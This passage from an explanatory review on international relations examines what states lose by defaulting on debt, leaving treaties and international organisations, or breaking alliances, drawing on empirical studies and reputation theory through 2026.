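Trade did not generally fall after defaults before 1914. Mitchener and Weidenmier applied a gravity model to that period and found that defaulters traded more with Britain, the main creditor, than the model predicted. Trade fell only after a supersanction, by about 30 per cent in Venezuela, 20 per cent in Greece and more than 40 per cent in Egypt. They suggest that in Egypt and Turkey rulers could no longer borrow to import luxuries, and that merchants may have turned to smuggling when tax collection improved.

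A recession could explain much of the modern decline in trade, because people buy fewer imports when they are poorer. Another possible cause is the loss of trade credit, the short-term loans and bank guarantees that allow traders to ship goods before receiving payment. Bulow and Rogoff considered cutting off this credit an important sanction. Bolivia and Peru lost much of theirs after confronting their creditors in the 1980s, and President Corazon Aquino of the Philippines said the threat of losing it had forced her government to sign a debt agreement.

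Lost trade credit is a reputational penalty if banks doubt that the country will pay, and a direct sanction if they turn down profitable business to force payment of an old loan. The resulting fall in trade looks the same in both cases.

The evidence on foreign investment fits the idea of punishment better. Sandleris describes work by Miguel Fuentes and Diego Saravia, who found that after a default, companies from the unpaid creditors' countries invest substantially less in the defaulting country, while companies from other countries invest more. If investors had only learned from the default that the government was unreliable, both groups should have become more cautious. The difference could come from deliberate retaliation, or investors who have lost money, or whose neighbours have, may take the default more seriously as a warning.

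### Creditors in court

Private creditors can also sue a defaulting government without their own government imposing sanctions. The United States in 1976 and Britain in 1978 passed laws that made it easier to sue foreign states over commercial debts. *Can bond vigilantes be reassured by a higher economic cost of default?* (Niermann, 2025) cites research by Julian Schumacher, Christoph Trebesch and Henrik Enderlein to support the view that lawsuits have become a more important part of the cost of default. About 70 per cent of international government debt in recent decades has been under New York law, so rulings there affect many countries.

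Lawsuits hurt most when a country depends on a few exports that creditors can trace. After Chile nationalised its copper mines, the American company Kennecott had courts seize bars of Chilean copper abroad. Bulow and Rogoff report that Kennecott received more in compensation than the mines' earlier book value. After the Republic of Congo defaulted, American investment funds went after its oil and for several years blocked payments for its exports, its main source of foreign currency. A government can benefit from settling even a suit it might eventually win if the suit ties up its cargoes and bank accounts in the meantime.

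Direct sanctions were harder to impose on Argentina, which defaulted in 2001. Most of its bondholders accepted new bonds worth much less than the old ones. NML Capital, an investment fund, refused and sued for full payment. In 2012, NML persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval ship, but an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it.

A ruling in New York the same year did far more damage. The old bonds contained a *pari passu* clause, a promise to rank them equally with Argentina's other foreign debts. Bulow and Rogoff had noted in 1989 that most bank loans to developing countries included such a clause. The court decided that Argentina was breaking this promise by paying the holders of its new bonds and giving NML nothing. It ordered Argentina to pay NML in full whenever it paid the new bondholders, and it forbade the banks that handled the payments from helping Argentina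 evade the order.

This meant Argentina had to either pay NML everything it demanded, a fairly small debt, or stop paying the much larger debt it owed to creditors who had already accepted a loss. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal in June 2014. Argentina sent the money for those creditors to its bank in New York, but the bank could not pass it on, and in July the country defaulted again. A new government settled with NML in 2016.

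The court could stop Argentina's payments as they passed through New York, so NML did not need to find and seize property worth as much as its claim. Stopping the payments also hurt the new bondholders, who had no dispute with Argentina. Bulow and Rogoff's bargaining model misses a further problem because it treats the lenders as a single negotiator. If one creditor can refuse a settlement and later collect in full, others have less reason to accept a loss, so a strong sanction can make a default harder to end.

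Niermann uses the Argentine litigation to examine whether harsher penalties make default less likely elsewhere. The study tracks how dollar bonds of Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Peru reacted to 23 American rulings in cases against Argentina. These rulings changed what creditors might do to the five countries without directly changing their economies, which avoids the usual difficulty of separating the effects of a default from those of a recession. When a ruling led investors to expect to recover 1 per cent more after a default, their estimate of the likelihood of a default within a year fell by 0.46 per cent.

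Penalties might have this effect by preventing panics. Suppose a government has a debt falling due and default would cost it 25. If lenders offer new loans, repaying costs the government only 21, so it repays. If they refuse, it has to cut spending suddenly and repaying costs it 30, so it defaults. Lenders who fear a default will therefore refuse to lend, which causes the default. If courts raise the cost of default to 35, the government will repay either way, and lenders have no reason to panic.

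But the government will still default if a deep enough recession makes repaying cost more than 35, and it will then suffer more than it would have under the milder penalty. In Niermann's model, a short-sighted government that has repeated bad luck borrows more and more from creditors who punish default severely, until it has a large debt and faces a harsh penalty if it defaults. Niermann's evidence is also limited to what investors expected, so it does not show that any of the five governments repaid a debt it would otherwise have defaulted on.

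### Comparing punishment with the other explanations

Most studies examine one reason for repaying at a time. Eberhardt put four into a single statistical model: concern for reputation, fear of punishment, domestic politics and spillovers from crises in other countries. The data cover up to 114 developing and emerging economies from 1970 to 2015. The main calculations use 102 of these economies, which had a total of 141 debt crises.

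The model estimates how likely a country is to enter a crisis in a given year, based on its situation in the three years before. It also includes ordinary economic conditions such as debt, inflation and foreign reserves. Eberhardt measured each of the four explanations indirectly:

- for reputation, the share of years since 1950 that the country had spent in default, and the time since its last default
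- for punishment, how costly the country's trade was compared with other countries' trade, both in general and with five major creditor countries
- for domestic politics, how democratic the country was and how long its political system had lasted
- for spillovers, economic conditions in other countries or, in another version, the number of other countries in crisis

Reputation and spillovers had the strongest links with default. Eberhardt could not distinguish the effect of either measure of punishment from zero. The model with all four explanations had an 83 per cent chance of rating a randomly chosen crisis year as riskier than a randomly chosen calm one. Leaving out punishment reduced this only to 82 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaving out reputation reduced it to 79 per cent, and leaving out spillovers reduced it to 78 per cent.

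Countries were less likely to default when they had spent more of their past in default, and Eberhardt takes this to mean that a bad record disciplines a government. But this result for reputation could arise without any such discipline, because the model in effect compares each country with itself at other times. A country that defaulted only once, in 1982, had a clean record until then and a blemished one afterwards. Its worse record would therefore go with fewer defaults even if the date of the default had been pure chance.

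The weak result for punishment is also hard to interpret. Eberhardt could not observe threats and had to assume that governments whose trade was already costly would fear reprisals more. But a government might fear a lawsuit over its oil shipments, and general trade costs would not reflect that fear. And if every borrower faced much the same threat, it could deter many defaults without helping to predict which countries would default.

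Many of the crises were not defaults in the ordinary sense. Of the 174 crises in the full data, Eberhardt counted 113 because the country received exceptionally large official loans, mainly from the International Monetary Fund. Governments often take such loans to keep paying their private creditors, who then have nothing to punish. A test that combines these rescues with defaults may miss an effect that punishment has only after defaults.

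## Do states that leave treaties and organisations pay a lasting cost?

Leaving a treaty is usually lawful, unlike defaulting on a debt, but other states may still trust the leaver less or resent having to carry on without it. Two large research projects found that states lose some cooperation after they leave, but the results suggest different answers about who withholds it.

### Fellow members join fewer treaties with the leaver

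In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt used the United Nations' public register to track 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. States ratified or otherwise joined these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times. Most withdrawals were uncontroversial. When the World Trade Organization replaced an older trade agreement, for example, states left the old agreement as they joined the new one. Schmidt excluded such cases, leaving 572 unilateral exits, in which one state withdrew while others remained bound. Because one exit often prompts more, the main analysis uses only the first exit from each treaty, 222 in all.

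Schmidt measured cooperation by counting how many of the leaver's existing treaties each other state joined each year. In 1975 Canada joined four treaties to which the United States already belonged, so Canada's count towards the United States for that year is four. The other state decides whether to join, so a fall in this count reflects the behaviour of the leaver's partners more than the leaver's own. Leavers joined fewer treaties themselves after an exit, but they cut back about equally with fellow members and with other states.

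States might join fewer treaties after an exit for unrelated reasons. Schmidt therefore used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change among non-members of the treaty from the change among its members over the same years. In an invented example, two members join an average of 1.5 of the leaver's treaties before the exit and 0.5 after it, a fall of 1. Four non-members join an average of 1 before and 0.5 after, a fall of 0.5. The fall among non-members is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the exit accounts for the remaining 0.5.

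The subtraction works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the exit. To make this more likely, Schmidt matched each member with up to five non-members that had similar power, political systems and trade with the leaver, and that had joined the leaver's treaties at a similar rate over the previous four years. Schmidt also checked the result by treating each exit as if it had happened two years earlier. Members showed no decline in the years before the real exit, so gradually worsening relations are an unlikely explanation.

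Over the seven years beginning with the exit, fellow members joined 7.9 per cent fewer of the leaver's treaties than the comparison predicts. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four. An average treaty has about 25 members, and each joins 2.1 of the leaver's other treaties a year, which would come to 368 ratifications in seven years. An exit would reduce that total by about 29, to 339. Schmidt found no significant change among non-members.

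The penalty is lasting but modest. Ten years after the exit, members were still joining fewer of the leaver's treaties than they had before it. But the 29 missing ratifications amount to little more than one for each of the 25 fellow members over seven years. With a discount factor of 0.95, they are worth about 24 ratifications today, less than half of what those members would normally provide in a year. A government might accept that loss for a fairly small gain, unless one of the missing ratifications was for a treaty it badly wanted others to join.

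Even 7.9 per cent may be too high. Schmidt also ran ordinary regressions, which do not match members with similar non-members. These also show a fall, but a smaller one of 2 to 3.4 per cent, or roughly 7 to 13 ratifications out of 368. In the regressions, neither exits before about 1980 nor exits from treaties with fewer than 19 members had a clear effect.

### Distrust or resentment?

Schmidt concludes that this penalty comes from damaged relations with the states that remain in the treaty, not from a loss of reputation. Those states feel that the leaver has abandoned a shared commitment, and they have to defend the treaty in public and bear any losses the exit causes. If an exit showed that a state was unreliable, non-members should become more cautious too, since the United Nations publishes treaty withdrawals and any government can learn of them. On average, they do not.

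In the village with the combine harvester, this would mean that the other owners avoid the farmer who quit, while the seed merchant still gives him credit. The merchant has no grudge, so he should have been the first to ask for cash if the farmer had shown himself to be a bad risk.

However, non-members may have seen nothing to worry about. The leaver broke the treaty's own rules on notice in only 2 of the 222 cases. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees, and China gave none instead of six months when it left the International Rice Commission. Everyone else left by the rules, and non-members could reasonably take that as a sign that these states respect their agreements. States that simply stop complying rarely appear in the register as leavers. The calm of non-members therefore shows how they respond to lawful exit,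 and they might respond quite differently to a breach.

Outsiders may also fail to notice a withdrawal. Few foreign ministries outside the International Rice Commission, for example, probably paid much attention when China left it. Schmidt replies that if members reacted more only because they were better informed, the gap between members and non-members would be widest for small treaties, which outsiders hear least about. Instead, the effect is larger for treaties with 20 or more members. But when a major power leaves a treaty, which outsiders almost certainly notice, non-members also join slightly fewer of its treaties on average. A theory based on reputation would predict this, though the decline is small and Schmidt doesn't test it separately.

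Members may also have better reason than outsiders to treat an exit as a warning, because it shows how the leaver behaves towards states in their position. As with foreign investment after a default, the injured parties may be retaliating, or they may take the warning more seriously because they were the ones harmed.

A sudden change of policy could also explain part of the result. If a new government turns against a group of former partners, it may leave their treaty and quarrel with them over other matters in the same year. Schmidt's check for declines before the exit would miss this, because the decline would not have begun by then.

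A state that stays out of a multilateral treaty because it resents one party also gives up the cooperation of all the others. Few governments would reject a valuable agreement with sixty countries to snub one of them. If resentment does explain the missing ratifications, the treaties involved are probably mostly ones that the state did not much need or could join later.

### Which exits provoke a reaction

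Schmidt expected members to react more strongly when an exit hurts them directly. A state that leaves a trade or defence treaty can take advantage of partners still bound by it. Leaving a human rights treaty mostly affects the state's own people, and the harm from leaving an environmental treaty is slow and falls on members and non-members alike.

The data included 129 first exits from economic or security treaties and 112 from human rights or environmental ones, with some treaties counted in both groups. After either kind of exit, members joined fewer of the leaver's treaties in the same group. But only exits from economic and security treaties clearly led members to join fewer in the other group as well. This spillover weakened when Schmidt left out treaties in both groups. It is also limited evidence about security, since only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties.

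Leaving hurt states more when the exit was prominent, either because the state was a major power or because the treaty was one of the big agreements deposited with the UN Secretary-General or the founding charter of an international organisation.

Few states have left security agreements, so Schmidt studied one case closely. In March 1966, President Charles de Gaulle announced that France was leaving NATO's status of forces agreement, which set out the legal position of allied troops stationed in one another's countries. The alliance had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels, and the American defence secretary estimated the cost of moving American forces at 175 to 275 million dollars.

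De Gaulle had talked for years of leaving NATO, and the alliance had begun to prepare in 1965, but the allies were still furious. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations and reprisals. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, nonetheless asked de Gaulle whether the order to remove American troops included the dead in military cemeteries. Senior American officials urged West Germany to let French troops stay only on terms that France would reject, and the German chancellor agreed. These were attempts to punish France, beyond what was needed to protect the allies from an unreliable partner.

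Countries outside NATO reacted differently. Schmidt searched two months of the *Japan Times* and found 46 articles that mentioned France and NATO, but no statements on the crisis by Japanese officials. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Neither response is good evidence of trust in France, because Japan had little at stake and the Soviet Union had a strong reason to encourage a split in NATO whether or not it expected France to keep its promises.

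From 1966, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France than would be expected from the behaviour of non-members. Their cooperation began to recover around the time of de Gaulle's death in 1970 and returned to its earlier level by 1972. Many allies had blamed de Gaulle personally and expected France to return once he was gone. France's case was unusual, because across the full set of exits the penalty was about the same whether or not the departing state changed its leader in the following years.

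### What states lose when they leave organisations

The second project covers 534 formal international organisations, meaning bodies with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas looked for every exit by 198 states from 1914 to 2022. They found 488, of which 387 were voluntary withdrawals and the rest suspensions.

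The chapter *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) reports three penalties. Analysts who assess political risk for investors rate states that have withdrawn as riskier. These states are also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states are less likely to sign later treaties with them. The last finding agrees with Schmidt, whose estimates of 2 to 8 per cent suggest the size of the effect.

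The first two penalties suggest that outsiders react. A risk analyst has not lost a partner and has no quarrel with the state that left. The UN General Assembly, which fills the temporary seats, includes many states that never belonged to the organisation. If analysts mark a country down for going back on a commitment, that is a reputational penalty in the strict sense. The size of the penalty also depends on the previous reputations of the state and the organisation, which would make sense if observers were revising their beliefs.

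Analysts may instead be reacting to whatever caused the exit. A government that has taken power in a coup, or has just fallen out with its neighbours, is a worse risk for investors whether or not it leaves an organisation. A state whose views have moved away from everyone else's will struggle to win votes at the United Nations even if it never leaves a treaty or organisation. The five permanent members of the Security Council do not have to stand for election, so they have no reason to worry about losing the chance of a temporary seat.

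Money is a different matter. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas looked for material losses after withdrawals from economic organisations, which make up more than half of all international organisations, and found that on average they were limited. They had expected this for three reasons:

- States tend to leave when they have little to lose.
- They can replace what they lose. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States and formed their own Alliance of Sahel States.
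- Leaving can bring gains. Canada left three organisations after an austerity budget in the early 2010s, which saved it money.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) that about half of the states that leave an international organisation eventually rejoin it. The United States, for example, left UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, under President Reagan and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

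A state loses much less by leaving if it expects to return. If the state in the earlier example expects to rejoin after five years, the loss of membership benefits deters it from leaving only if it would gain no more than about 26, instead of 114.

### When leaving is popular at home

Governments also weigh penalties abroad against what they can gain at home. Investment treaties are a good example, because many let foreign companies take a government to arbitration, and large awards to those companies can anger voters. Most of these treaties have only two parties. Schmidt excluded two-party treaties because the register often doesn't show which side ended them, so evidence about them has to come from other sources.

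Huikuri (2024), in *Terminating to Renegotiate?*, studied how Ecuador and Indonesia ended investment treaties, partly by interviewing policymakers. Some of these exits led to negotiations for new treaties, but Huikuri found that governments were unlikely to leave just to get better terms. Leaving became attractive when political gains at home made up for the damage to the country's reputation abroad, and any new negotiations were a secondary benefit.

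Leaving can make a government more popular at home immediately, while the damage to its reputation is spread over many years. In the earlier example, the reputational penalty could deter a patient government from leaving for a gain of up to 57. If the president is thinking mainly of the next election and has a discount factor of 0.8, the same penalty deters leaving only for gains of up to 12. Two countries are too few to show how often this happens, and Huikuri's cases do not measure the damage to reputation, but they do show that a government can expect such damage and leave anyway.

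Leaders can also gain personally from leaving, and a lower risk rating is unlikely to deter a leader who fears prison. Burundi left the International Criminal Court in 2017, after the court began looking into human rights abuses there. The Philippines left in 2019, under President Rodrigo Duterte, after the court announced that it would investigate his "war on drugs". Vabulas said in an interview with Khan (2025), *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*, that states which actually leave the court are often trying to escape accountability, though this did not work for Duterte.

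### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. That number overstates the change, because according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research, only six are formal organisations of the kind that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count. The United States belongs to about 90 such organisations. Some of the other bodies on the list, such as the United Nations University, have no member states and so no membership to give up. Even so, leaving six would be a record, since the country had previously left 18 formal organisations in total and never more than two in a year.

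The six include the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the International Tropical Timber Organization. The United States is staying in the United Nations, where it has a veto on the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. IDDRI's *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations* adds that it has also stayed in bodies where its economic interests are at stake, notably the World Trade Organization and the International Maritime Organization.

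Other recent American exits are more important. The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, and it formally left the World Health Organization on 22 January 2026. So far the clearest result is that the remaining members have carried on. Those of the World Health Organization agreed a pandemic treaty, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that they might not have managed it if the United States had taken part. *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026) describes a survey in Argentina in which news of the American exit from the Paris Agreement hardly changed people's support for that agreement or for international law.

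It is too soon to look for a lasting penalty from the American exits. Schmidt estimates that ratifications fall by 5.3 per cent in the first year after an exit. For an average treaty with 25 members, that would be about three missing ratifications out of 52, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation in a single case. The effect was largest after four years. Governments are also often slow to register treaties, which is why Schmidt's 2023 article ends its data in 2010. The effects of the American exits will also be hard to separate from those of everything else that has strained the country's relations since 2025, such as new tariffs.

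In a different kind of case, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared a Russian attack. Their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Russia had never joined the convention, so membership denied these countries a weapon that their most likely enemy could use.

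Tomz argued that lenders judge a default by its circumstances, and the same reasoning suggests that these five countries will lose little trust. Most governments in their position would be tempted to do the same, so the exits are weak evidence that the five are unusually unreliable. Many of their closest partners are also NATO allies that face the same threat. The exits may mainly damage the convention itself, because other members now know that states may leave it when they feel threatened, which is when its rules matter most.

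### States leave when leaving is cheap

Researchers can measure the cost of leaving only for states that left, and a state is more likely to leave if it expects the cost to be low. This affects all the evidence above, as withdrawals from the organisations for lead, zinc and tropical timber illustrate.

Suppose ten states would each gain 50 by leaving an organisation, but the penalty for leaving would be 10 for the first state, 20 for the second, and so on up to 100 for the tenth. The first four leave. The fifth would break even and stays, and the other five stay because they would lose more than they gained. A researcher who studies the four leavers will find an average penalty of 25, although the average for all ten states is 55. The data leave out the five states that the penalty deterred, which would have faced penalties of between 60 and 100.

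Schmidt's comparison still has this problem, because it can give a sound estimate of the penalty for the 222 exits that states made, but not of the penalty for exits they didn't make. Some of Schmidt's results suggest that those would have been penalised more heavily, since the penalty was larger for leaving prominent treaties and the charters of organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found withdrawals from only 90 of the 534 organisations.

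Selection can also make leaving look more damaging than it is. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states are more likely to leave when their policies have moved away from those of the other members, or when their power is declining. Such a state would probably attract fewer partners even if it stayed. Matching and the check for earlier declines reduce this bias in Schmidt's study, so the 7.9 per cent figure more likely understates than overstates what a typical member would lose by leaving. The evidence on risk ratings and Security Council seats is more vulnerable to this bias, because a government's drift away from its partners could cause both the exit and the penalty.

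States withdrew from an organisation in only 2 per cent of the country-years since 1914. They may have stayed because they feared the consequences of leaving, but many organisations ask little of their members, and most members may never have wanted to leave. The low rate of withdrawal therefore does not show how strong the deterrent is.

Threats are a better guide to which states wanted to leave, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that states carry out about 10 per cent of them. But some of the states that stayed did so because they got what they wanted. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, and withdrew the threat after the other members agreed to terms that lowered its costs.

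## Does a broken promise in one field cost a state in others?

Kehoe and Cole argued that a government may repay its lenders because it would also lose the trust of its allies and trading partners if it defaulted. Scholars of international law disagree about whether distrust spreads from one field to another.

### The value of a good name

Guzman (2006) argues in *Reputation and International Law* that reputation is a main reason states obey treaties. A state that others trust can get more in return for its promises, so it may keep an inconvenient promise now to get better terms in later negotiations.

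How much others learn from a state's conduct depends on how great a burden it is to keep the promise. In Guzman's model, others know the burden and have an idea of how much the state is willing to bear. Suppose they expect a state with a good reputation to keep any promise with a burden below 60, and a state with a bad reputation to keep only those below 20. If the burden is 10, both states will keep the promise and nobody will think better of them. Iceland, for example, could not improve its reputation by promising not to invade Lesotho. If the burden is 100, everyone expects both states to break the promise, so doing so harms neither's reputation. This could happen when a government in the middle of a civil war cannot safely send officials to enforce an environmental treaty. Conduct is informative when the burden is between 20 and 60. A state with a good reputation then damages it by breaking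 the promise, while a state with a bad reputation improves it somewhat by keeping the promise.

Guzman claims only that reputation is one influence among several. It can decide the outcome when a state has almost equal reasons to keep a treaty and to break it, but it will not restrain a government that has much to gain from breaking it. According to *The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster, 2009), a later book by Guzman gives reputation a larger role and compares the effects of a breach to ripples on a lake, which are strongest at the point of impact and weaken with distance.

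### Why one state may have several reputations

*Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) starts from the fact that a state often keeps some agreements much more reliably than others. At the time, the United States was behind on its United Nations dues but had paid its NATO bills. Officials at each organisation knew about both records and planned according to the US record with their own organisation.

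Downs and Jones think that states mostly break agreements because keeping them has become harder, and that this happens at different times for different agreements. A recession can make it hard for a government to keep its tariffs low but may have little effect on how it treats prisoners. In the village with the combine harvester, a farmer who misses a payment because of a drought is a worse risk for the seed merchant, but his neighbours can still rely on him to take his turn on the fire watch. A breach should therefore reduce trust only in agreements that the same sort of trouble would affect.

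Distrust also spreads from agreements that a state values highly to those it values less, but not the other way. Suppose one trade treaty is worth 10 a year to a state and another is worth 50. If a recession raises the cost of keeping each of them to 30 a year, the state will break the first and keep the second, so its partners in the second have no cause for alarm. But if it breaks the treaty worth 50, its partners in the smaller one should expect it to break that too.

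Small states therefore have the most to learn from a powerful partner's breaches. When Haitian forces turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince, an American official complained that America's credibility had suffered. Downs and Jones reply that the incident would not have made any German official doubt America's commitment to defend Germany. A small country that thought it mattered no more to Washington than Haiti did had more reason to worry. In alliances and trade agreements, where a state can break its word to one partner at a time, reputation gives the most protection to strong states, which need it least.

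Sceptics of international law have used this argument to play down reputation altogether. Guzman answers that separate reputations make each act count for more in its own field. For example, if a state has made 20 promises, five of them about trade, and breaks one of the five, it has kept 95 per cent of its promises overall but only 80 per cent of those about trade. If its trading partners judge it only on its trade record, it has more reason to keep its trade promises. But separate reputations also give it less reason to keep promises in fields where it wants little from others.

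Brewster thinks this is a serious weakness for problems such as climate change. Climate treaties protect something all states share, and they need wide participation to work. Barring a state from later climate treaties because it missed its emissions target would harm the climate more than the breach did. Distrust could deter such a breach only if it spread to fields like trade, where states can turn a partner away without doing such harm.

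States sometimes respond to a breach in one field by withdrawing cooperation in another, but Downs and Jones argue that they usually do so to punish. A state that wants to punish a partner withdraws cooperation where that will hurt the partner most, while a state that distrusts a partner protects itself where it expects to be hurt most by the next breach. The United States at times threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of China's human rights record, but did not threaten to keep it out of environmental or arms agreements. This threat was a direct sanction and does not show that American officials expected China to break trade rules.

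Downs and Jones admit that observers have a demanding task under their theory, because they have to keep track of many agreements and estimate how much each is worth to every state. Observers who cannot do this may judge a state by its record as a whole. New states and new regimes are also likely to have a single reputation at first, because they haven't had time to build different records in different fields.

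### Whose reputation is it?

Treaties bind states, but governments decide whether to obey them. Brewster points out that a government may not be in office long enough to care about its country's reputation. And if other states expect the next government to behave differently, an election can quickly repair that reputation.

Many commentators said that President George W. Bush's administration had harmed America's reputation by violating the Geneva Conventions at Guantanamo Bay. In Brewster's account, how long the harm would last depends on what other states blamed. If they blamed the administration, a new one with different views could easily restore trust. If they blamed American voters, restoring trust would take a series of elections won by more moderate leaders. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents great freedom in wartime, it would take a change in the constitution or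 a long record of restraint.

In this last case, the reputation belongs entirely to the country. It could help others predict the country's conduct, but it would give a president little reason to behave well, because no single president could do much to improve it.

Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, replies that foreigners find another country's domestic politics hard to read, so its record remains useful to them even when its government changes. Blandford adds that the same people have long made the decisions in several of the countries Western governments find most threatening, such as Iran and North Korea.

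### Do observers look at the past at all?

Some political scientists doubt that a state's past conduct has much effect on what others expect of it. Daryl Press found that leaders in a crisis judged whether an opponent would stand firm by its present power and interests, not by what it had done before. Jonathan Mercer argued that a reputation forms only when observers attribute a state's conduct to its character. If they attribute it to circumstances, they will expect it to change when the circumstances do. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had earlier found that leaders constantly worry about what others will infer from their actions, but seldom draw such inferences themselves.

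Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, give three reasons why historical records may hide the effect of past conduct. Officials rarely write down what everyone in the room already knows. Past conduct may also shape their view of an opponent's interests. For example, an official who writes that a country cares about an island may think so because the country once fought for it. And governments mostly back down when they expect doing so to harm them little, just as states mostly leave treaties when leaving does them little harm.

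Press and Mercer also studied resolve, a state's willingness to risk war. A state could back down in a crisis and still keep its treaties. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review essay, describes growing agreement that reputation matters in world politics, but criticizes researchers for concentrating on resolve and neglecting other kinds of reputation.

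Renshon and colleagues tested whether people use a country's past behavior to predict what it will do next. In August 2014, 1,804 Americans recruited online read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. They were randomly assigned to read that Country A had either stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes. The researchers also varied whether the same leader was still in power and how much control the leader had over foreign policy. Participants then estimated how likely Country A was to back down this time.

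Those who had read that Country A stood firm in the past put the chance that it would do so again at 80 per cent on average, compared with 35 per cent among the others. This 45-point gap was about the same whether Country A was stronger or weaker than its opponent. When leaders had complete control over foreign policy, past conduct changed the estimate by 51 points if the same leader was in power and by 28 points if there was a new one, a difference of 23 points. When leaders had very little control, the difference was only 16 points. People evidently attach reputations to both countries and leaders, and the leader's reputation matters more when the leader makes the decisions.

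Readers of such a short story have little else to go on, which probably exaggerates the effect. Renshon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran, countries about which people already had opinions. Past conduct still changed the average estimate by 34 points, from 32 to 66 per cent. A change of leader reduced the effect by less than in the first experiment, by 11 points for an influential leader and 5 for a weak one. Backing down is not the same as breaking a treaty, and officials with intelligence reports may judge differently from people taking an online survey. Even so, the results make it unlikely that observers ignore the past.

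The experiments also show why Brewster's question about governments matters. The example country owes 21 and has an ally whose help is worth 2 a year. Suppose the ally withdraws all its help after a default and restores some of it when the leader changes four years later. If distrust then falls from 51 to 28, as it did in the first experiment, and the lost help shrinks in proportion, the country goes on losing about 1.1 a year. At 5 per cent interest, the whole loss is worth about 25 today, which is more than the country owes, so default is a bad choice for the country. But only about 7 of this falls within the leader's term, so a leader who ignored everything after it would default.

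### What states pay for breaking alliances

Alliances provide better evidence about promises, because a state that fails to help an ally as agreed has broken a very important promise. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, found that states' treatment of earlier alliance commitments affected both their later alliances and their later conflicts. States that had honoured their commitments were more likely to find new allies. Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, also found that past conduct affects a state's chances of forming alliances, using a model in which the effect of a violation fades over time.

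Gibler treated reputation as belonging to the leader, so that a new leader started afresh, whereas Crescenzi and colleagues treated it as belonging to the state. Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, prefer the second approach because alliances generally outlast the leaders who sign them. Experiments by Renshon and colleagues suggest that reputation belongs partly to the leader and partly to the state.

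States still form alliances with partners that have broken their word, and Narang and LeVeck tried to explain why. They counted 71 violations of two-member alliances between 1919 and 1989 and looked at the alliances the violators joined afterwards. Each past violation made it about 4 per cent more likely that a state's next alliance would have three or more members instead of two.

Larger alliances spread risk, as a portfolio of different bonds does. If an ally has a 40 per cent chance of staying out of a war it promised to join, a state that relies on it alone has a 40 per cent chance of fighting alone. With three such allies, the chance that all stay out is 6.4 per cent if they decide independently. If the same crisis would keep all three at home, having three is no safer than having one. Narang and LeVeck found that members' records of violation were less correlated in larger alliances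 than in two-member ones, as they would be if states were spreading risk carefully.

A state also held about 5 per cent more two-member alliances for each additional violation by its least reliable ally. This may again be a way of spreading risk, but Narang and LeVeck warn that a state with many allies is more likely to have an unreliable one by chance. They also found that unreliable allies tend to be militarily stronger, which helps explain why others accept them. Michaela Mattes, whose work they summarise, found that states write more precise treaties with partners that have let others down. A state that abandons an ally can usually find new partners, but on more guarded terms, just as most governments that default can find new lenders.

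The circumstances of the breach matter too. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, found that violations count less against a state when many others are also breaking their alliances. This fits Guzman's model, because others learn little about a state from a breach that almost any state would have committed. Tomz makes the same argument about governments that default during a slump.

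These studies show that breaking alliances harms a state's reputation as an ally. Only Gibler's finding about conflicts partly tests whether the harm spreads to other fields, and even that finding concerns security. The results fit a single general reputation and the separate reputations that Downs and Jones describe equally well.

### When rivals respond by arming

Guzman doubted that reputation could do much to enforce arms agreements or the laws of war, because a bad reputation would at most make future treaties harder to get, which seemed a minor loss when a country's security was at stake. Blandford argues that this overlooks a larger consequence. A state that breaks a security commitment looks dangerous as well as unreliable, so its rivals may arm, form alliances against it, or refuse informal help such as the use of their bases and airspace. In Blandford's account, Soviet violations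 of the Allies' wartime agreements helped bring together the American-led alliances of the early Cold War.

A state that breaks an arms treaty is usually building weapons, which would alarm its neighbours even without a treaty. Blandford accepts this but argues that the breach makes the alarm worse. If a treaty allows each member 1,000 tanks, a member that builds 1,050 has hardly changed the military balance, but it has signalled to all its neighbours at once that the limit does not restrain it. Game theorists call such a signal a focal point, something that lets people coordinate without discussing it first. The signal is weaker if other states already think the treaty is out of date, as many did of the Treaty of Versailles by the time Germany openly broke it in the 1930s.

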